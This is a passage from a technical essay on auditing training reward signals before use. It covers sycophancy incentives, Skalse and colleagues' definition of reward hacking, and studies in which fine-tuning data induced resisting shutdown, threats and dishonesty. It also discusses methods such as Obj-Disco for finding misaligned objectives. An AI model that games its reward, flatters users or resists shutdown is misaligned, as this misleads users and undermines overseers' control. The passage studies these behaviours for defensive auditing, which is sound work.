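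A second rule from Everitt and colleagues covers what the policy responds to. It starts by deleting any observation that doesn't help to predict the score. If a directed path still runs from a variable to the decision, the best policy may depend on that variable. Their example is a model that predicts university grades from an applicant's high school. It never sees the applicant's race, but race influences which school people attend, so its predictions can come to depend on race. Thumbs-up feedback has the same structure:

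$$\text{user's opinion} \to \text{prompt} \to \text{response}$$

The opinion also affects the click, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. A policy can therefore gain by matching its answer to opinions it infers from hints in the prompt. Flattery and agreement are both sycophancy, but they are separate incentives in the diagram, and removing one does not remove the other.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to redesign an objective. In their example, a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, so it can increase its reward by shifting the user's opinions towards posts that are easy to predict clicks on. They suggest rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises the score. This works only if the predictor does not learn the effect of earlier posts on the user, which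 might mean training it on posts that people saw individually.

That catch applies to the invented assistant in the register, whose user-approval score comes from a model that predicts clicks. No user reads the rollouts during training, so the diagram of training leaves out the user's mood. The incentive to flatter remains, though, because past users clicked thumbs-up partly because an answer had pleased them, and a model that predicts their clicks well will give higher scores to pleasing text. An auditor needs one diagram for how people produced the clicks and another for how training uses them.

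These diagrams are better at ruling out incentives than at confirming them. If there is no path, there is no control incentive, but a path means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce one. The graph can't show whether the path through mood is stronger than the path through solving the problem, which is what a developer most needs to know about thumbs-up data. The rules also assume a single decision and an optimal policy, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive completely.

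### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

It would be convenient if a reviewer could read a metric carefully enough to certify it as safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. They compare a proxy, which is the score used in training, with the true reward, which is what the developer actually wants. Writing $J$ for a policy's expected score, the pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

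$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, it is possible to move to a policy that looks better and is worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values each clean room at 1, rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning both other rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. Rewarding all three rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the values. It is safe if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth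 2.5) over cleaning the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot following a fixed plan. If it can act at random and the reward covers only the attic and bedroom, cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing, even though the owner values that twice as much as having the attic cleaned half the time.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The result still holds for only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic.

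A language model chooses its words with some probability, so it is a policy of this kind. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | True value | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The grader puts the answers in the right order, but it can still score a worse policy above a better one because the gaps between its scores don't match the gaps in true value. A policy that always flatters scores 0.8 and is worth 0.2, while one that picks the candid or the useless answer with equal probability scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. For a single prompt, a score that varies between answers avoids this error only if it equals the true value multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. No reward model trained on people's choices will meet this condition exactly.

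Adding more signals offers no escape, since a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation fits this reasonably well if the vocabulary and length are limited and the state includes everything written so far. A bigger reservation is that the definition is so strict. It counts a tiny reversal as much as a catastrophic one, and it includes reversals between policies that training would never move between. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward may never be hacked. In the three-answer example, the true value would never fall as β rises under the idealised training formula, because the grader has the order right. In general, whether the true value rises or falls depends on the covariance between the grader's scores and the true value among the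 responses the model is currently writing, which an auditor can measure.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This applies when a developer picks one of five checkpoints, but the developer's own metric may still be hackable. To find out, the developer would have to compare the metric with a trusted measure of quality on all ten pairs of checkpoints.

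A reviewer can reject a metric by inspection, because finding one low-effort alternative that scores well is enough. They cannot approve a metric unconditionally unless it perfectly matches what the developer wants. Otherwise, approval has to be limited to a particular starting model and a limited amount of optimisation pressure, and followed by a check of the result. Skalse and colleagues similarly advise developers to use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate it before deployment.

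### How well people predict side effects

Even someone who correctly predicts a model's scores may not know what else it will learn. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people predict this for fine-tuning data. They mention a real case in which a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The problem was discovered only after deployment.

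Only dozens of cases like this are known, so Ye and colleagues built a system to search for more. It generated small datasets, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, and looked for datasets that read like ordinary training material but produced one of eight chosen behaviours. These included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and writing as if in the 19th century. The search yielded 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

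Ye and colleagues then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked them to predict which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. They discarded the answers of four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

| | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
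| Named the behaviour the search was aiming for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance is as high as 50% in the first row because many datasets produced several behaviours. Ye and colleagues discovered this after the study and changed the scoring to allow for it. The change makes the model's 86% look more impressive than it is. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to produce. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the researchers. The second row is the fairer comparison, and the model did far better than the people there too.

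The researchers took some care, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and they were more accurate when they said they were more confident. But the test was harder than everyday auditing in one important respect, because the search had selected datasets whose effects were difficult to predict. People would surely do better than 63% on ordinary data, where training on rude replies makes a model rude. The study shows that there are many unpredictable datasets, but it doesn't measure how often a developer would run into one.

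The experiments' small scale is another reason for caution. Each dataset had only about 150 examples, far fewer than developers use. The side effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. However, 72% of the datasets had their intended side effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. Among the datasets that every automated predictor had gotten wrong, 53% did.

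Data is also only an analogue of a metric. A fine-tuning dataset contains the text the model will imitate, and the hard part is predicting how what it learns will generalize to other situations. With a metric, the auditor first has to predict which responses will score well, which the researchers in this study did not have to do. The two are most alike in rejection sampling, where a metric selects the responses that become the fine-tuning set and an auditor can read them before training starts. In reinforcement learning, an auditor cannot read the training examples in advance because the model writes them during training, and what it writes changes with every update.

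## Measuring which behaviours a metric scores higher

Reasoning from rules and diagrams can identify a behaviour that a metric might reward, but an auditor has to score real responses to find out how strongly the metric rewards it. The auditor takes a few hundred prompts from the training set, samples many responses to each from the current model, and labels whether each response shows the behaviour before seeing any scores. The auditor then scores all the responses with the new metric. For each prompt, the reward gap is the mean score of the responses that show the behaviour minus the mean score of those that don't.

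The test needs no training run. Researchers have tried versions of it on public reward models, but developers haven't reported using it on a new signal before training.

Comparing scores within each prompt matters because scores also differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. For example, users might ask one easy question and one hard question, each containing a false claim.

| | Answers that agree with the claim | Mean score when agreeing | Mean score when correcting |
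|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard question | 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both pooled | 30% | 0.48 | 0.62 |

On each question, agreeing scores 0.1 more than correcting. When the answers are pooled, correcting has the higher average, because most of the agreement occurs on the hard question, where every answer scores badly. Training depends on the score difference between answers to the same prompt. GRPO, for instance, subtracts the average score of the group of responses to the same prompt. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes the related conjecture that an honest answer has to receive a higher reward than the sycophantic answers in its own group, although its four experiments could not distinguish this from a difference in reward variance.

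A single prompt gives a very noisy estimate. If scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, as the invented assistant's approval scores do, and three of 16 responses show the behaviour, the standard error of the gap is about 0.38. Averaging over 400 such prompts cuts it to about 0.02.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a measurement translates into behaviour after training. They start from the idealised policy introduced earlier, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. (The proof also allows a graded label, such as a rating of how strongly the response agrees.) For a given prompt, the trained policy is

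$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The frequency of the behaviour after training is the average of $g$ under this policy, and the formula turns it into a weighted average under the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}$$

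Now subtract the starting frequency $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, multiplying and dividing it by $Z$ to get a common denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{\beta r}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The last step follows from the definition of covariance. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ across the starting model's responses. The right-hand side involves only those responses, so an auditor can estimate it from the sample.

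When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)$. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting frequency $p$ and reward gap $\Delta$, that covariance equals $p(1-p)\Delta$, which gives

$$\text{change in frequency} \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\, \Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all responses and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident enough to keep its answer whatever the user believes.

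For larger β the auditor needs the exact version. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over responses with the behaviour, and $m_0$ the average over responses without it. Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by their ratio:

$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If all responses with the behaviour score the same, and so do all responses without it, the ratio is simply $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

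### Comparing with the run that omits the metric

It is tempting to compare the predicted frequency with the frequency in the starting model. That comparison can make a harmful metric look harmless.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its responses. The existing reward signal scores agreement 0.2 points below correction, and a proposed new signal scores it 0.3 points above. The developer gives the new signal a share λ of the total weight and leaves the rest to the old one. Scores are constant within each group, and β is 5. The combined gap is

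$$\Delta = -0.2\,(1-\lambda) + 0.3\,\lambda = 0.5\,\lambda - 0.2$$

| Share of the new signal (λ) | Combined gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 13.2% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 24.3% |

At λ = 0.2, agreement falls from 20% to 13.2%, which looks like an improvement. Without the new signal it would have fallen to 8.4%. At λ = 0.4, a before-and-after comparison would find no change, though agreement is more than twice as common as it would otherwise have been. The right comparison is therefore with the run that leaves the new metric out. (The approximation for small β would put that run at 4%, so it is too rough at this β.)

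The new signal can raise agreement without rewarding it, by weakening the signal that discourages it. If the new signal had a gap of zero and took half the weight, the combined gap would be −0.1 and agreement would end at 13.2%. OpenAI suspected that this kind of weakening had happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Keeping the old signal's weight and adding the new signal on top prevents this in the idealised formula but not under GRPO, because the new signal makes the totals vary more and GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

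Besides measuring the new metric, an auditor doing this calculation needs the gap for every existing signal that affects the behaviour, multiplied by the weight that training actually applies to that signal.

### When the average gap has the wrong sign

Scores are seldom constant within a group, and a few exceptional responses can outweigh the average. Imagine a behaviour that appears in 20% of responses. It scores 0 in 95% of those cases and 2 in the other 5%, while every response without it scores 0.3. The behaviour scores 0.1 on average, so its gap is −0.2 and the simple test predicts that it will decline. The exact calculation uses

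$$m_1 = 0.95 + 0.05\,e^{2\beta}, \qquad m_0 = e^{0.3\beta}$$

| β | Frequency of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 18.9% |
| 1 | 19.6% |
| 2 | 33.5% |
| 3 | 68.2% |

The behaviour declines at first, but by β = 2 it has risen to about 34% of all responses. The high-scoring kind has grown from 1% of responses to 25%, while the zero-scoring kind has shrunk from 19% to 9%. In effect the label covers two behaviours, such as flattery that fails to please and flattery that delights, and the auditor needs to find out what distinguishes them. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which agreement scores reliably well but a few outstanding corrections overtake it once β is large.

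The remedy is to calculate $m_1/m_0$ at every β that training might reach, instead of relying on the mean. Shapira and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 100. But the calculation can only use responses the auditor has collected. If 1% of responses get the high score, a sample of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of them.

The same trap exists in rejection sampling, where the developer keeps the best of $N$ responses. Shapira and colleagues proved an exact counterpart of their theorem for this case:

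$$\text{change in frequency} = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response, so only the ranking matters. In the invented example, keeping the best of 4 responses cuts the behaviour from 20% to 4%. Keeping the best of 16 gives 15%, and keeping the best of 32 gives 28%, so someone who tested only a small $N$ would wrongly conclude that the metric discourages the behaviour.

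### Experiments on agreement with false claims

To see how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user, Shapira and colleagues used a public set of factual questions. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they used one set of instructions to get 64 responses that agreed with the user and another to get 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the responses with three public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

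Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer. Because correction scored higher on most prompts, a single average over the whole set could easily have hidden the prompts where agreement scored higher.

They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model (a fine-tuned version of Llama 3) answer them, and kept the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. As $N$ grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. The test is limited because they used the same reward model to measure the gaps and pick the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on staged responses from one model carries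 over to the natural responses of another.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of Llama trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. That fits the theory, but they don't say it was trained on any of the three reward models, so the result can't confirm their measurements.

The main weakness is that the responses were staged. To get agreeing responses, Shapira and colleagues told the model to support the user's stance and never admit that it could be wrong, which probably made those responses more assertive and encouraging. They acknowledge that this style may explain some of the gap, but they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

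In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta came closer to a direct test in training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one scoring rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric and measured how often the model agreed when it should have objected.

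| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement under the emphasising rubrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By step 250, all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. The difference kept growing, as the theory predicts when optimisation pressure rises. The final rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

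These effects are modest, even though the values were chosen to produce them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that training amplifies a preference already present in a judge, but it gives little reason to think that rubrics about kindness generally make models sycophantic.

### Subtracting a penalty for the behaviour

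Knowing the gap also allows a developer to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount κ from the score of any response that agrees with a false claim, where

$$\kappa = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They proved that this is the smallest possible correction as measured by KL divergence. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, it produces the one closest to the policy that training would otherwise have reached.

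When scores are constant within each group, κ equals the reward gap. When the new signal has half the weight, a penalty of 0.05 brings agreement back from 24.3% to 20%. In the example with rare high scores, the penalty at β = 2 is 0.35, even though the average gap is negative.

The guarantee uses the starting model as its baseline, which can be too lenient. Without the new signal, training would have reduced agreement to 8.4%, and matching that takes a penalty of 0.25, five times as large. Setting a separate κ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false claim. This single value keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They didn't train a model with either version.

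In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, to score how sycophantic a response is. They subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same prompt.

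A model gave feedback on 300 poems, either without knowing the user's opinion or after the user had said they liked or disliked the poem. When Papadatos and Freedman used the original reward to select the best of up to 32 answers, the user's opinion affected the feedback more as the number of answers grew. When they added the penalty to the reward, the opinion affected the feedback less. They left the penalty's effect on other qualities to later research.

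Their result comes from selecting among existing answers, which applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. A model trained against a detector for thousands of steps may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, a risk Shapira and colleagues warn about.

### Telling apart features that occur together

A reward gap for agreement doesn't prove that the metric responds to agreement. Agreeing answers may also be longer, warmer or better written. One way to separate these features is regression, which Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied to an open-source reward model. Their equation for the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$ is, in slightly simplified notation,

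$$r_{ij} = a_i + \sum_k b_k\, f_{k,ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_{k,ij}$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the score that the features leave unexplained, and $a_i$ absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt share. The coefficient $b_k$ is then a within-prompt reward gap for feature $k$, with the other labelled features held constant.

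Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in a dataset of 160,800 response pairs that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They then scored the responses with two versions of the reward model, one trained on that dataset and other data, and one trained only on the other data. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 without Anthropic's data to 2.09 with it. The coefficient for eloquence, which they class as an unintended feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Anthropic's data had its intended effect, but the reward model still scored eloquent responses higher.

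Regression works only on features that someone has labelled and that vary separately. If warmth and agreement nearly always occur together, it can't reliably separate their effects on the score. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature when the others could predict more than 80% of its variation.

Another approach is to edit a response so that only one feature changes, then score both versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that language models asked to make such edits also make changes that weren't requested. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a typo-filled film review so that it began with a consonant instead of a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. An auditor who overlooked the typo corrections would attribute the whole increase to the opening consonant.

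Reber and colleagues solve this by editing twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the edited review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both edited versions are free of typos, so comparing them isolates the effect of the opening letter, which should be about zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from double editing stayed near zero, while the errors from single editing and plain comparison grew. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions of editing and add to the score independently of the feature. It costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

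Double editing can also overturn accepted findings. Plain comparison indicated a strong preference for long answers in several leading reward models, but the preference was much weaker when measured with double editing.

Edited pairs can also help show whether a preference is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collects human judgements on 100 edited pairs for each feature, such as heavy jargon, and counts how often the reward model disagrees with the majority of human judges. *DynaCF* (2026) instead strips the preferred answer of its formatting, wordiness or tone and checks whether the reward model still prefers it.

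To forecast the effect of training, though, the auditor should still use the plain within-prompt gap, provided the responses come from the model about to be trained. If that model's agreeing answers are longer and the metric scores longer answers higher, then by the theorem, training should increase agreement, even if agreement itself doesn't affect the score. Edited pairs are for deciding what to fix, which here would be the reward for length.

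If the two measurements differ greatly, the forecast may also be unreliable. The idealised formula reweights whole responses, so it never separates length from agreement in a response that has both, but a real model might learn to write at length without agreeing. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a model trained with that reward model.

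### Behaviours missing from the samples

If no sampled response shows a behaviour, the covariance is zero regardless of how the metric would score it, so a zero gives little assurance that the behaviour will stay rare. A behaviour absent from 1,000 sampled responses could still have a true frequency of 0.3%, and with a score gap of one point at β = 5, it would end up in 31% of responses.

The choice of starting model affects how often a behaviour appears in the samples an auditor scores. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. When the user objected without giving a reason, models that had only been pretrained largely kept their answer. Every later checkpoint gave way more often than the pretrained model it came from. An auditor who sampled only the pretrained model would therefore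 have had few examples of sycophancy to score.

Staged responses, like those that Shapira and colleagues collected, show how the metric would score a behaviour, but not how often the model would produce it unprompted. Behaviours can also appear for the first time during a run. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that models develop new behaviour when they train on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, and hypothesises that strange language can arise as a side effect.

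### Wrong or ambiguous labels

Even a good labeller distorts the measurement. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 responses. Suppose a labeller is right 92% of the time, whether or not the behaviour is present, and its mistakes are unrelated to the score. For a behaviour in 20% of responses, the measured gap is 72% of the true one. For a behaviour in 2% of responses, it is only 19%, because most of the responses labelled as showing the behaviour don't show it. The covariance shrinks less, to 84% of its true value in both cases. An auditor with imperfect labels should therefore forecast from the covariance and treat the measured gap for a rare behaviour as an underestimate. If the labeller and the metric share a bias, for instance because both are built on the same model, the labelling errors are related to the score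 and can create a gap where there is none.

Different labellers may use the same word for different things. The appendix of the longer preprint, *SEAL* (2024), describes relabelling 1% of the dataset with two smaller models. Their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness, but some of the labels for sentiment and eloquence were entirely uncorrelated. The finding about harmlessness is therefore better supported than the one about eloquence.

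A label such as "agrees with the user" can also be too broad, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. An auditor worried about sycophancy therefore has to label whether the user's claim is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for public datasets of human preferences, and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
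|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, the preference for agreement is slightly stronger in Anthropic's data than in Chatbot Arena's. But on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement does harm, the preference is about seven times as strong in Chatbot Arena's data as in Anthropic's.

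Yao and colleagues found that the term "sycophancy" covers two separate behaviours. Pretrained models already defer to a claim that appears in the question, and they defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The habit of dropping an answer when the user objects arises later. Sycophancy is usually measured by how often the model changes its answer, but this rate depends on both the force of the user's claim and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Training that only made a model more certain would lower the rate without making the model any less deferential.

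### When the model moves away from its starting point

The theorem uses samples from the starting model to forecast the whole run, which becomes harder as training goes on. Shapira and colleagues also derived a local version:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g, r)$$

Whether a behaviour becomes more or less common at any moment depends on the covariance among the responses the model is then writing. Repeating the test on later checkpoints can therefore warn an auditor before the behaviour becomes more common. In the example with rare high scores, the behaviour stands at 19.6% when β reaches 1, still slightly below where it began. But the high-scoring kind now makes up 28% of its cases, and the reward gap has gone from −0.2 to +0.26. Fresh samples would show that the metric had begun to score the behaviour higher, which an auditor who only counted the behaviour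 would miss.

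## Searching for rewarded behaviours nobody thought to list

An auditor can measure a reward gap only for a behaviour that someone has named. If nobody suspects that a metric favours invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects, nobody will label those links or measure the gap. A longer list helps only as far as people can guess what to put on it, and the researchers Ye and colleagues tested were poor at guessing side effects.

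Three recent methods search without such a list. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which compares a model's answers at different points in training and has a language model describe the changes that explain the reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) searches preference data for whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploitation. All three papers test their methods on open models.

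| | Obj-Disco | Searching preference data | Adversarial Reward Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Saved checkpoints, and the reward for any response | The preference pairs, the starting model and a tool for interpreting its activations | A reward model, including its internal activations |
| When it works | After a training run | Before training | Before the main run, though it needs a training run of its own |
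| What it produces | A short list of objectives with weights | Ranked descriptions of how preferred responses differ | Suspect responses, and a score for how suspect each one is |

### Reconstructing a reward from checkpoints

Obj-Disco treats the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a weighted sum of simpler scores that a person could understand:

$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_k c_k\, o_k(x,y)$$

Here $o_k$ measures how well the response meets objective $k$, such as being long or being specific, and $c_k$ is the objective's weight. The search starts with an empty list and adds one objective at a time.

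1. Take four or five checkpoints from a training run and have each one answer the same 100 randomly chosen prompts.
2. Compare the actual reward for each answer with the sum of the objectives found so far. Keep the 25 prompts with the largest squared error, averaged over the checkpoints.
3. Show a language model the successive answers to three of these prompts at a time, along with the objectives already on the list. Ask it for two new objectives that would explain how the answers changed.
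4. Have a judge model score the answers on every candidate. Fit the weights on the earlier checkpoints, measure the error on the last one, and pick the candidate that reduces it most.
5. Add that candidate to the list if other judgements based on its description agree with the scores, and if its average score follows a smooth curve from one checkpoint to the next.
6. Repeat until the list is as long as the auditor wants.

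The checks in step 5 are lenient. Chen and colleagues use two models to confirm the scores, but one of them is the model that gave the scores. The smoothness test allows a typical error of about a third of the scale.

To see how much of the reward they had recovered, they trained a second model on the recovered objectives and divided its real reward by that of a model trained on the original signal. The ratio exceeded 90% in every setting of the main comparison, whether they had built the reward from three known objectives or used an existing reward model. Asking for the whole list of objectives at once, from a random sample of prompts, sometimes came close but varied more between runs.

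A ratio of 90% can overstate the share of incentives the search found, because the calculation doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If a model started at 0.8 and training on the real signal raised it to 0.9, a copy that learned nothing would still score 0.8, a ratio of 89%.

Two studies with people recruited online were less flattering. In one, 20 participants looked at successive answers to four prompts and chose which of four objectives described the trend. They were right 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples. With random examples they were right 25.5% of the time, no better than guessing. In the other, 16 participants saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four alternatives:

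| Source of the alternative answer | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Model trained on the all-at-once list | 27.1% |
| Model before this training | 20.6% |
| Model trained on objectives from a filtering method | 16.7% |

The recovered objectives do reproduce some of the original behaviour, but most of the time people thought another answer was closer.

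### Looking for misaligned objectives

The safety case study is closer to an auditor's problem. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to score well on a public reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from the harmful-request portion of Anthropic's preference data. They then ran 34 searches and had a language model flag clearly harmful objectives.

Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective in 20 of the 34 searches, or 58.8%. The filtering method did so in 20.6%, and asking for everything at once never did. In one search, the objective of being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific, clear advice and 0.27 for length. Other searches identified objectives of including more personal or sensitive details and using more prejudiced language.

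Obj-Disco's closest competitor chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives instead of proposing new ones. It succeeded in 44.1% of searches, and the difference from Obj-Disco's rate could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that an open-ended search beats a good list. It also doesn't test a list written from imagination, because Chen and colleagues generated the 15 objectives from sampled answers.

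Obj-Disco still missed the problem in 14 searches, and different searches found different things, so an auditor should run it several times and pool the results. If repeated searches were independent, three of them would find at least one misaligned objective 93% of the time. The choice of prompts probably matters too, since the success rate was 32.4% with random prompts in step 2 (p = 0.051).

The same method can help a developer choose between reward models, though it requires a trial run with each. Chen and colleagues used two versions of the Skywork reward model to train the same Llama model on the same prompts. The larger version favoured refusing unethical requests and validating the user's feelings, while the smaller one favoured disclaimers and cautious ambiguity.

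### Why a good fit can leave out a rare incentive

Chen and colleagues select prompts by average error so that the search finds systematic trends rather than outliers. The search is therefore likely to miss incentives that apply to only a few prompts.

Suppose a reward adds one point for an unwanted behaviour, but only on one prompt in 1,000. A random pool of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. A model trained without this incentive would lose at most 0.001 points of average reward, so the 90% ratio would hardly change. But the incentive is as strong as any other on the affected prompts, where at β = 5 it would raise the behaviour from 10% of answers to 94%.

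### Searching preference data before training

An auditor can look for such narrow incentives earlier if the developer trains on preference pairs, which each contain a preferred and a rejected response. Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on these pairs without a separate reward model. Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs from the developers of Olmo 3.

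To find differences that nobody has named, they need a vocabulary that nobody had to write, and they get it from a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

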